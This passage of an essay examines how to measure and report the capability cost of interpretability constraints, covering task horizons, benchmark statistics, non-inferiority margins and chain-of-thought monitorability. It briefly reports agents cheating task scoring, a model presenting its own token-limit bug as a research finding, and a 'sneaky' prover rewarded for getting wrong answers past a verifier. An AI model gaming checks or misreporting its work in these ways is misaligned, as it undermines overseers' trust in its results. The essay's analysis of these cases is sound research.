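$$p^n = 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ the horizon is 69 steps, and with $p = 0.98$ it is 34. On a benchmark, 98% looks almost the same as 99%, but the error rate has doubled, and when errors are rare the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate.

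A constrained model with "90% of baseline" reliability on each step would do far worse, and the damage depends on how good the baseline is:

| Baseline reliability per step | Baseline horizon | Horizon at 90% of that reliability | Share of horizon kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 steps | 2.1 steps | 68% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 steps | 4.4 steps | 33% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 6.0 steps | 9% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 6.5 steps | 1% |

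The formula gives the horizon only if its assumptions hold and we know the model's reliability on the steps that the task requires. A benchmark score is an average over questions of very different difficulty, so the table doesn't imply that a model with 90% of its baseline's score keeps 9% of the baseline's horizon. The missing tenth may all come from questions harder than any single step of the task, in which case the horizon might not change at all.

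### When models repair their mistakes

Programmers often make mistakes and still finish long projects because they test their work. If a model with per-step reliability $p$ notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, only the rest do lasting harm, so its effective error rate is $(1-p)(1-r)$. Ignoring the steps spent on repairs, a model that is 99% reliable per step and repairs nine errors in ten has a horizon of 693 steps instead of 69.

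Repairing errors lengthens the horizon but doesn't necessarily protect it from a constraint. If the constrained model is 98% reliable per step and still repairs 90% of its errors, its horizon is 346 steps, half the baseline's. If the constraint also lowers the repair rate to 80%, the horizon drops to 173 steps, a quarter of the baseline's. Standard benchmarks rarely measure repair, so a developer with a very precise estimate of reliability per step could still overestimate the horizon by a factor of two.

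Accumulated errors may also make further errors more likely, because a language model reads its own earlier output as it continues and its training rewards plausible continuations.

### An experiment with running sums

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of its five-letter words. In every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers could add as many turns as they liked without making any step harder. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

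All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, if reliability were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce such a short horizon, so reliability probably fell as the task went on.

Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones with equally good first steps. This matters for interpretability constraints because researchers often describe a constrained model as equivalent to an ordinary one trained with less compute. If a constrained model also behaves like a smaller one on long tasks, it could match its baseline on short questions but last for far fewer turns. The experiment included no constrained models, so this is only an analogy.

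To find out why reliability fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the text itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but errors in those answers still made them less accurate.

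Self-conditioning requires an earlier mistake, so it can't explain Qwen3-32B's short horizon, which is measured only up to the first mistake. It matters in tasks where a model can recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery harder. A constrained model that makes its first error sooner would spend more of such a task with its own errors in context.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models do not see their reasoning from previous turns, and they seldom referred to earlier answers, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason at length. Asking those models to check their own work only partly solved the problem.

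In a final experiment, the researchers measured the longest list of words each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, handled over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

Short tests could hardly have distinguished GPT-5 from Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 1,900. On a test of 1,000 single additions, both would most likely have scored 100%.

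Adding numbers is very different from real work, where a model chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a bad one. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A long sum can also be split into parts, so a model might find a shortcut that avoids going step by step.

### Task horizons in human hours

Realistic tasks have no agreed definition of a single step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) justifies this measure on the grounds that AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle more with stringing the steps together.

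METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays experienced people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people also start without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced employee's.

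METR does not count separate short problems as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a huge text for one fact doesn't count either, since many people could share the search. A sparse-attention version of Llama 3.2 1B passed a retrieval test without measurable loss, but by this standard the test involved a long text, not a long task.

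METR's results also show how far real tasks depart from the $p^n$ formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only independent slips had decided its results, it would have had about an even chance on every task as long as its horizon, and would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them. Much of the outcome depended on whether a task required something GPT-5 couldn't do.

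The gap between horizons at different success rates points the same way. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a factor of eight. Under the $p^n$ formula, the factor would always be

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1.$$

A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the kind METR fits, has this form for horizon $h$ and task length $t$:

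$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The two published horizons give $\beta = 2/3$. At that slope, doubling the task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success from 50% to 39%, whereas compounding alone would lower it to 25%. The exact slope is uncertain because METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one, as METR (2026) has pointed out.

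An interpretability constraint could shorten a model's horizon by making every step slightly less reliable, or by removing a skill that some of the tasks need. The horizon alone doesn't show which happened, but running each task several times could. If the steps became less reliable, the model would sometimes fail tasks it had always completed, whereas if it lost a skill, it would fail the tasks that need that skill every time.

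### How precise are current horizons?

The older tasks no longer measure the best models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set included few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those were often guesses. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

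In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a constraint that halved a model's horizon would put its developer 3.6 months behind. A drop from 69 steps to 6, as in the compounding example, would take nearly 13 months to make up.

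Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and the trend applies to work that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, but the staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The comparison combines different tasks and scoring methods, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, a constraint's effect on tidy, checkable tasks may be a poor guide to its effect on ordinary work.

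Small samples also make it hard to compare a constrained model with its baseline. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two more successes raised the horizon noticeably. On the curve above, halving a model's horizon lowers its success rate on tasks at the original horizon from 50% to 39%. With 14 tasks tried once each, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is 13 points, which is larger than that 11-point drop. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 300 such tasks per model, or fewer if both models attempt the same tasks and the researchers compare the results task by task.

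Cheating can also distort measured time horizons. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. A constrained model that found fewer ways to trick the scoring program would have a shorter measured horizon even if it were just as good at the work.

### Equal averages and unequal work

Even the models with the highest overall benchmark scores can fall short on longer, less tidy work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it would apply to an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

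Two models that are close on the overall index can also rank in the opposite order on one kind of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Neither developer built its model under an interpretability constraint, so these scores don't measure how much such a constraint reduces capability.

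Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the same two models tied on Epoch's own tasks in an October round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A single task can therefore move the average by up to nine points, so the tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good at such work.

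A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that a supervisor would have rejected or sent back every one of these results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It didn't recognize the token limit as a mistake, which would have been easy to fix, and presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

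### What readable reasoning costs

Only one kind of interpretability constraint has been tested much on strong reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can try to keep this text clear enough for people or other models to check. The constraint applies only to the text, not the network, so some of the computation may never be written down.

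In an early study, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only for correct answers to school-level mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. They then trained it in a game with a small verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is right. The main model earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, while a "sneaky" version earned reward for getting wrong ones accepted. As this training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the main model's solutions.

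The model also became more accurate, but less so than one trained for correctness alone. The researchers call the difference a legibility tax. The tax is visible only in a comparison with that second model, which had the same opportunity to improve but didn't have to be checkable. A comparison with the starting model hides the tax, because accuracy went up. Because the problems were short, the experiment can't show whether the tax grows or shrinks on long tasks.

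A developer could try to preserve accuracy by letting one model solve the problem without the interpretability constraint and having another rewrite the solution for readers. This can work, but readers would then be checking an account written afterwards, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), measures the extra compute needed for monitorability, which is how well an observer who reads a model's reasoning can detect things about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and gain monitorability while keeping about the same capability, but each answer would take more computation. With invented numbers, if the smaller model needs a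 quarter of the computation per token but writes six times as many tokens, each answer takes 50% more computation. A comparison of benchmark scores would not show this increase.

The same work found that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not materially reduce monitorability. If that continues to hold, developers could keep reasoning fairly readable just by not training it to look a certain way, and they would lose almost no capability. The loss would be larger if a less readable form of reasoning turned out to work much better.

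In the running-sum experiment, models failed after a handful of additions without written reasoning but managed hundreds with it. This suggests that a rule that kept reasoning short for the reader's convenience could greatly shorten the tasks models can complete. A rule that made each step explicit might do little harm, since long tasks seem to need explicit steps anyway.

### Why small interpretable models can't settle the question

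Nobody seems to have published results on long agent tasks for a weight-sparse, concept-bottleneck or interpretable modular language model. The existing models would probably fail such tasks with or without their constraints. A typical weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues reads at most 256 tokens, too few for the instructions of many agent tasks. Steerling-8B solves 44.4% of the word problems in GSM8K. At that rate, it would solve two in a row about 20% of the time and three in a row about 9% of the time. Its unconstrained peers average almost the same score on GSM8K, so they would do no better.

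These are also mostly base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in using tools, checking results or recovering from errors. Much of an agent's ability comes from this later stage of training. Two base models that both score zero on a day-long programming task might differ greatly after that stage, and the constraint could affect how well the training works. The weaker results of Steerling-8B's instruction-following version may be an example.

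### What a fair test would need

Researchers could begin with simple steps and existing models. The running-sum task suits small models because each step is easy. Monet's 4.1-billion-parameter version has a dense counterpart trained on the same data, and Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse-attention versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same text. Researchers would first check whether both models in a pair can do a single addition almost perfectly. If they can't, the researchers would have to train them on the task or choose an easier one.

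If errors were independent, a long test would add little to a big enough short one. Telling 99% reliability from 98% takes about 2,300 single steps per model. On chains of 69 steps, the same two models would succeed 50% and 25% of the time, and about 54 chains would reveal the difference, but those chains contain about 3,700 steps in total. The long test is still worth running because it can show whether the independence assumption fails more badly for the constrained model. Researchers can use each model's reliability on the first step to predict its horizon, then compare the prediction with the result. If the constrained model falls further short of its prediction than the baseline does, the constraint reduces performance on long tasks in a way that single-step tests don't measure. Giving both models records with and without planted errors would then help to separate trouble with long text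 from self-conditioning.

Researchers could run a version of the test on a much stronger model by inserting a sparse autoencoder. Gemma 2 27B kept 97% of its above-chance score on MMLU with one in place, and the same model without it is a perfectly matched baseline. But some autoencoders fail on passages longer than those in their training data, so the researchers would need one trained on text as long as the task.

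Measuring the constraint's cost on real agent work would require training a constrained and an unconstrained model with the same data and compute, then giving both the same training in reasoning and tool use. Both would need the same tools and token limit, and surrounding software tuned well enough that neither fails for avoidable reasons. The tasks should range from a few minutes of human work, so that even the weaker model finishes some, to well past the length at which the stronger model fails half the time.

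## How to report the cost

Researchers already have remedies for most of the errors described so far, but no developer of an interpretable language model seems to have used all of them in one report. The proposed form below combines them. Some of its parts are established practice. Statisticians have long compared two treatments on the same subjects, medical regulators check whether a loss stays within a limit fixed in advance, and OpenAI has published compute-equivalents. Other parts, including a score for the model without its bypass channel and a list of untested skills, have little precedent for constrained models.

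### A form that a developer could fill in

| What to report | Error it prevents | What it costs to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A matched baseline, with every remaining difference listed | Blaming the constraint for poor data, or overlooking its cost because of good data | Up to a second training run, or nothing if the constraint applies to a finished model |
| Score, chance level and above-chance retention for each skill | Hiding a lost skill in a mean, or a loss behind lucky guesses | Little, if the benchmarks have enough questions |
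| Compute-equivalent, with its scaling curve | Making a large loss look small on a wide scale | Several smaller unconstrained models |
| Extra loss on new kinds of input | Assuming that familiar tests predict unfamiliar ones | Building test sets that differ from the training data in known ways |
| Success rate against task length | Missing small errors that compound | Little for artificial tasks, a lot for realistic agent work |
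| Share of computation that bypasses the interpretable part, and the score without it | Crediting the interpretable part with abilities it lacks | Running the same tests again |
| Skills not tested | Mistaking missing evidence for evidence of no loss | Nothing |

The matched baseline is usually the most expensive entry. A developer who can't afford one at full size could train a matched pair at a tenth of the size and state that the result applies to that size. The list of remaining differences should cover training data, compute, total and active parameters, tuning, and the number of training runs.

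A cost report should also cover how the test extracts answers. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B to judge the sentiment of 100 sentences. The model scored 58% when its whole reply had to match the label, and 91% when a simple search pattern picked the label out of the reply. If a constraint makes a model wordier, strict matching could make the change in style look like a large loss of ability.

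Training four ordinary models for the scaling curve, with 1/10, 1/30, 1/100 and 1/300 of the baseline's compute, would add only about 15% to the compute used for the baseline. At least one of them should have a higher loss than the constrained model, so that the developer can read the compute-equivalent between measured points instead of extrapolating. The report should also give the increase in loss in nats.

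For new kinds of input, the developer should report how much more the constrained model's performance drops than the baseline's, separately for each kind. For long tasks, the developer should plot both models' success rates against task length, alongside the rates that the compounding formula predicts from single-step success rates.

For any bypass, the developer should report its average share and the score with the bypass removed, for each skill and on both familiar and unfamiliar text. The score is needed because the average share can be small even where the bypass decides the answer.

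Listing the untested skills takes little effort, but developers rarely do it. Arora and colleagues' software marks a missing measurement as unscored and leaves it out of the mean instead of counting it as zero. A published report could likewise print "not tested" next to each skill that wasn't measured. For Monet, that label would go next to programming, mathematics, written answers and long tasks.

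### A study that measured the price

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) nearly fills in the first two rows. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The interpretable classifier receives triples instead of the original sentences. One model splits each sentence into simple statements, and another turns these into triples such as "child, AtLocation, outdoors", using a fixed list of 28 relations. The system then adds general knowledge from a public database called ConceptNet, such as "girl, IsA, child". Someone who doubts an answer can check every triple the classifier received.

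The baseline is the same 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, trained on the original sentences. The researchers call the drop in accuracy the price of interpretability. They measured it on SNLI, which uses short image captions, and on three rounds of ANLI, which has longer passages and sentences that people wrote to fool strong models. Random guessing would get about 33% on all four tests.

| Test | Triples only | Text | Difference | Plain ratio | Above-chance retention |
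|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.7% | 91.6% | −1.9 points | 98% | 97% |
| ANLI round 1 | 56.5% | 70.4% | −13.9 points | 80% | 63% |
| ANLI round 2 | 46.2% | 57.2% | −11.0 points | 81% | 54% |
| ANLI round 3 | 46.3% | 55.3% | −9.0 points | 84% | 59% |

A developer who tested only on captions would have reported a drop of two points. Correcting for chance also changes which result looks worst. The drop in points was largest in round 1, but the classifier lost a larger share of its above-chance score in round 2.

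The choice of baseline matters just as much. Another version of the classifier scored 48.0% in round 2 and 44.9% in round 3, while the published scores of RoBERTa-large, an older text model, are 48.9% and 44.4%. Compared with RoBERTa, the constraint seems to barely lower scores on the two hardest tests.

Boufouss and colleagues also looked at where the two models disagreed. The triples often lost numbers, dates and small details in long passages, and "since 1953" and "in 1953" became the same triple. Mistakes about what a pronoun referred to also carried through to the answer. Adding about 600,000 training examples raised the average ANLI score by only 0.6 points, so the researchers blame the triples rather than a shortage of data.

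The study has several limits, most of which the researchers list. They trained the text baseline once and the SNLI classifier three times, with scores from 89.2% to 90.4%, and two of the three runs stopped early. They therefore treat the score gap on SNLI as an upper bound, about as large as the variation between runs. The ANLI scores also come from single runs, but the gaps there are much larger. These gaps include the effect of mistakes by the models that produce the triples, one of which got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI sentences, so a better extractor might narrow the gaps without any change to the constraint.

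Using the same classifier on both sides doesn't equalize compute either, because the text baseline doesn't need the model that writes the triples. That model has 9 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the classifier.

### Comparing two models question by question

A difference between two scores needs a margin of error, and researchers can estimate it much more precisely if both models answer the same questions. Here is an invented example with 2,000 questions:

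| | Constrained model right | Constrained model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Baseline wrong | 140 | 460 | 600 |
| Total | 1,340 | 660 | 2,000 |

The baseline scores 70% and the constrained model 67%, so the plain ratio is 96%. The constraint lost 200 answers and gained 140, for a net change of −60, or −3.0 points. With $l$ answers lost, $g$ gained and $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

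$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{l+g}{n}-\left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17-0.0009}{2000}} \approx 0.92 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −4.8 to −1.2 points. If the developer had published only the two totals, a reader would have to treat the scores as independent, and the interval would run from −5.9 to −0.1. Pairing the scores by question narrows the interval because the models mostly miss the same questions, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out.

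The table also shows that the constrained model got 14% of the questions the baseline had answered correctly wrong, which a ratio of 96% doesn't show. Some of those may be borderline questions whose results change from run to run. Testing the baseline twice with random sampling would show how many questions it gets right the first time and wrong the second without any constraint.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis and suggests a table that lists each difference with its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. These statistics are standard in other sciences, but Miller complains that language-model research has largely ignored them.

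Related questions can make the interval much too narrow. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such groups. They were 1.9 times as large as the ordinary ones on MGSM and three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage. If grouping among the invented questions widened the interval by a factor of 1.9, it would run from −6.4 to +0.4.

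A developer should also calculate in advance how many questions the comparison needs. In Miller's example, it takes about 970 questions to detect a true difference of three points four times out of five. With as many changed answers as in the table above, it would take about 1,500. By his formula, the smallest detectable difference on a 198-question test is about 13 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 if each answers ten times. He advises against making answers less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

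These intervals account only for chance in the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs. In the study by Boufouss and colleagues, those differences were about as large as the whole drop in SNLI performance from the interpretability constraint.

### Setting the largest acceptable loss

Developers often write that a constrained model shows "no significant difference" from its baseline. This result is easy to get with a small test. With the same proportions but only 100 questions, the invented interval would run from −11 to +5, which includes zero but also a loss of 11 points.

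Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is safer or easier to take than the standard one and they want to know whether it works nearly as well. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial they fix a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept, and the drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness (new minus standard) lies above $-\Delta$.

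The constrained model in the example passes with a margin of 5 points, because −4.8 is above −5, but fails with a margin of 2. Failing means that the developer hasn't ruled out a loss larger than 2 points. The true loss could still be smaller than that, since the interval extends up to −1.2. Without the pairing, the model would have failed at 5 points as well.

A constrained model can pass and still be worse than the unconstrained one. The model in the example passes at 5, but the whole interval lies below zero, so it is clearly worse. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, includes this case among the possible results of a trial.

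Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) apply the test to machine-learning models on grouped data in *Beyond Point Estimates*. They list better interpretability among the practical advantages that could justify using a slightly less accurate model.

The margin has to be public before the test, because a developer who has already seen the interval could choose a margin of 5 points. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) likewise strongly discourages setting or changing a drug trial's margin afterwards.

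### How to choose the margin

No single margin suits every purpose. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own equivalence test with a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, which allowed a loss of 8 percentage points. The difference measured in the trial was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment would also have passed with a margin of 4 points. In machine learning, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is especially harmful.

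That paper also notes that 2 points is the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show, but precision alone is a poor reason to choose a margin. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, the EMA wants researchers to say so rather than pick a margin they can meet.

To set the margin by which a new drug may be worse than the standard one, drug regulators often start with how much better the standard drug is than a placebo. In trials of streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks, the drug lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the low end of the confidence interval was 2.1. According to the FDA, a new drug had to preserve half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points.

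For a language model, random guessing can serve as the placebo. If the baseline scores 60% on two-option questions, it is only 10 points above chance, so a margin of 5 points would let the constrained model lose half of the above-chance score. To keep at least 80% of it, a developer would set the margin at 2 points.

The same rule is too generous for strong skills. A baseline that scores 85% on four-option questions is 60 points above chance, so a 20% margin allows a loss of 12 points. The EMA warns that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. A sensible rule, though only a proposal, would be to set each skill's margin at either a fixed share of the baseline's above-chance score or the largest absolute loss that people who rely on the skill would accept, whichever is smaller. For a programming assistant, that absolute loss might be 2 points for programming and 6 for trivia.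 A skill that fails should still count as a failure, whatever the overall mean.

Careless measurement also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because it tends to hide differences between models. This works against researchers trying to show that a model is better, but it can hide a loss when they are trying to show that the model is no worse. Benchmarks on which both models score near chance or nearly perfectly have the same effect.

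Regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a real difference, and a trial can demonstrate it by including a placebo group. A developer could likewise include an ordinary model known to be weaker, such as one of the small models trained for the scaling curve. If the weaker model also passes, the test wasn't sensitive enough.

### Finding the skills that differ

In the invented example, the whole net loss of 60 correct answers could come from 100 questions on long arithmetic, where the score falls from 80% to 20%. On the other 1,900 questions, the model would lose 140 correct answers and gain 140. The overall interval would not show this, so the developer has to divide the questions by skill.

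Dividing benchmark results by subject or question type works only for skills that somebody thought to list. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched for differences between two models without such a list. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. They combined these probabilities with a numerical description of each word's context, then trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of similar cases. They kept a group only if one model typically gave its words a clearly higher probability than the other did. A language model then described each group, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad descriptions.

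Nearly equal averages hid many differences. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, the smallest gap of any pair in the study, but the method found more distinct differences between them than between any other pair. For example, OLMo was better at certain separators and at HTML in reference sections, while Llama was better at quotation marks and tabs. A chat version of Llama had much worse perplexity than its base model but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

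None of these models has an interpretability constraint, and many of the differences concern formatting, which few users would count as a capability. The method also works one word at a time, so it would miss a failure that shows up only over a long task. Tjuatja and Neubig present it as a way to generate hypotheses. They tested eight such hypotheses on text the models wrote freely, and six held up. For a constrained model and its baseline, the method would need only their probabilities on existing text and could suggest which skills to test properly.

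### Correcting for many skills

The more skills a developer tests, the more likely it is that chance alone will make one look damaged. With 20 unaffected skills, each tested separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of skills. For 20 skills, this widens each confidence interval from 1.96 standard errors on each side to about 3.0.

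The largest measured loss among many skills tends to overstate the real loss. If 20 skills are tested, each difference in score has a standard error of 2 points, and no skill has really changed, the worst skill will still appear to have lost 3.7 points on average. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to find skills that seem to have declined and the other half to measure how much they declined.

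To claim that *no* skill lost more than its margin, the developer must show that every skill passes. Adding skills only makes that harder, so the developer doesn't need to widen the intervals, but does need more questions per skill. If the constraint does no harm and each of 20 skills has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about 1%. With a margin of 5 points and as many changed answers as in the invented example, one skill needs about 530 questions for an 80% chance of passing. For an 80% chance that all 20 pass, each needs about 1,200.

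*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to comparisons of several models, such as several constrained models with one baseline. In a test of six models on 1,497 questions, claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis both paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

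### Objections to the form

Small teams that can't do all of this can still do the statistics, which take almost no extra computation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that turns a table of individual answers into a paired comparison with an interval and can correct for multiple comparisons. When Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction. Reporting scores by skill, chance levels and the list of untested skills also takes almost no extra computation.

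Training a matched baseline costs money, and some teams will have to leave that row blank or fill it in for a smaller model. Their work can still be useful, but they would have to describe the result as a comparison with other developers' models, not as the cost of the constraint. If they also publish every individual answer, anyone who later trains a baseline could run the paired comparison.

Some people need a single number to make a decision, such as whether to deploy the model. An average is the right number if its weights match how people will use the model and gains on one task make up for losses on another. A company whose users mostly want translations might reasonably accept worse arithmetic. If either condition is uncertain, it is better to report the largest confirmed loss, with its interval and the name of the skill. A decision can also rest on whether every skill stayed within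 its margin, which gives a single answer without letting gains on one skill offset losses on another.

An interpretability constraint may also be worth a large loss. A hospital might prefer a model that is ten points less accurate if its staff can catch more of the errors. The form allows for that, but it keeps the size of the loss separate from the argument for accepting it.

Drug regulators handle such tradeoffs slightly differently. The FDA accepts that a wider margin may be justified if researchers have shown that the new drug has an important advantage. The EMA's draft doesn't let researchers widen the margin for an advantage they only expect, but they may weigh a modest loss against the advantage once the trial has demonstrated it. Developers could follow the EMA's stricter rule by setting the margin as if the constraint had no benefits, reporting any failure to meet it, and then arguing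 that the measured gain in interpretability outweighs the loss in capability.

### Measuring the interpretability gained

A developer can often reduce the capability cost by giving up some interpretability, so a figure for the cost means little unless the report also measures what the constraint achieved. Boufouss and colleagues gave one version of their classifier the original text along with the triples. This version could use the text to bypass the triples, so nobody can tell from the triples why it gave a particular answer. It scored 92.1% on SNLI, compared with 91.6% for text alone, so a report that gave only accuracy would make the constraint appear to improve capability.

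Measures of interpretability can mislead in the same ways as measures of capability. An average circuit size can hide tasks whose circuits are still enormous, and a few readable examples may be the best of thousands.

The most convincing evidence would come from people using the explanation, for example to predict the model's mistakes on new input or to find faults that researchers had planted. Boufouss and colleagues did not measure how readable their triples are, but they suggest a study in which people correct wrong answers by editing the triples. The comparison group should have the same amount of time to work on the unconstrained baseline with the best available tools, such as a sparse autoencoder. Otherwise researchers would credit the constraint with insight that people could have gained without it.

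Developers could state the result the way *Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines an efficiency gain. A method has such a gain if its outcome passes the non-inferiority test and it uses less of some resource, with an interval for the saving that excludes zero. A developer could claim an interpretability gain if the method's outcome passes the same test and the method helps find more faults, with an interval for the increase that excludes zero.

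The gain will often be harder to measure than the loss, because people are slower and more expensive to test than models. Suppose, in another invented example, that one group finds 60 of 100 planted faults in the constrained model and another group finds 45 of 100 in the baseline. The gain is 15 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 29, even if every fault counts as an independent trial. The developer would know the gain in interpretability only to within 14 points, compared with two points for the loss of capability.
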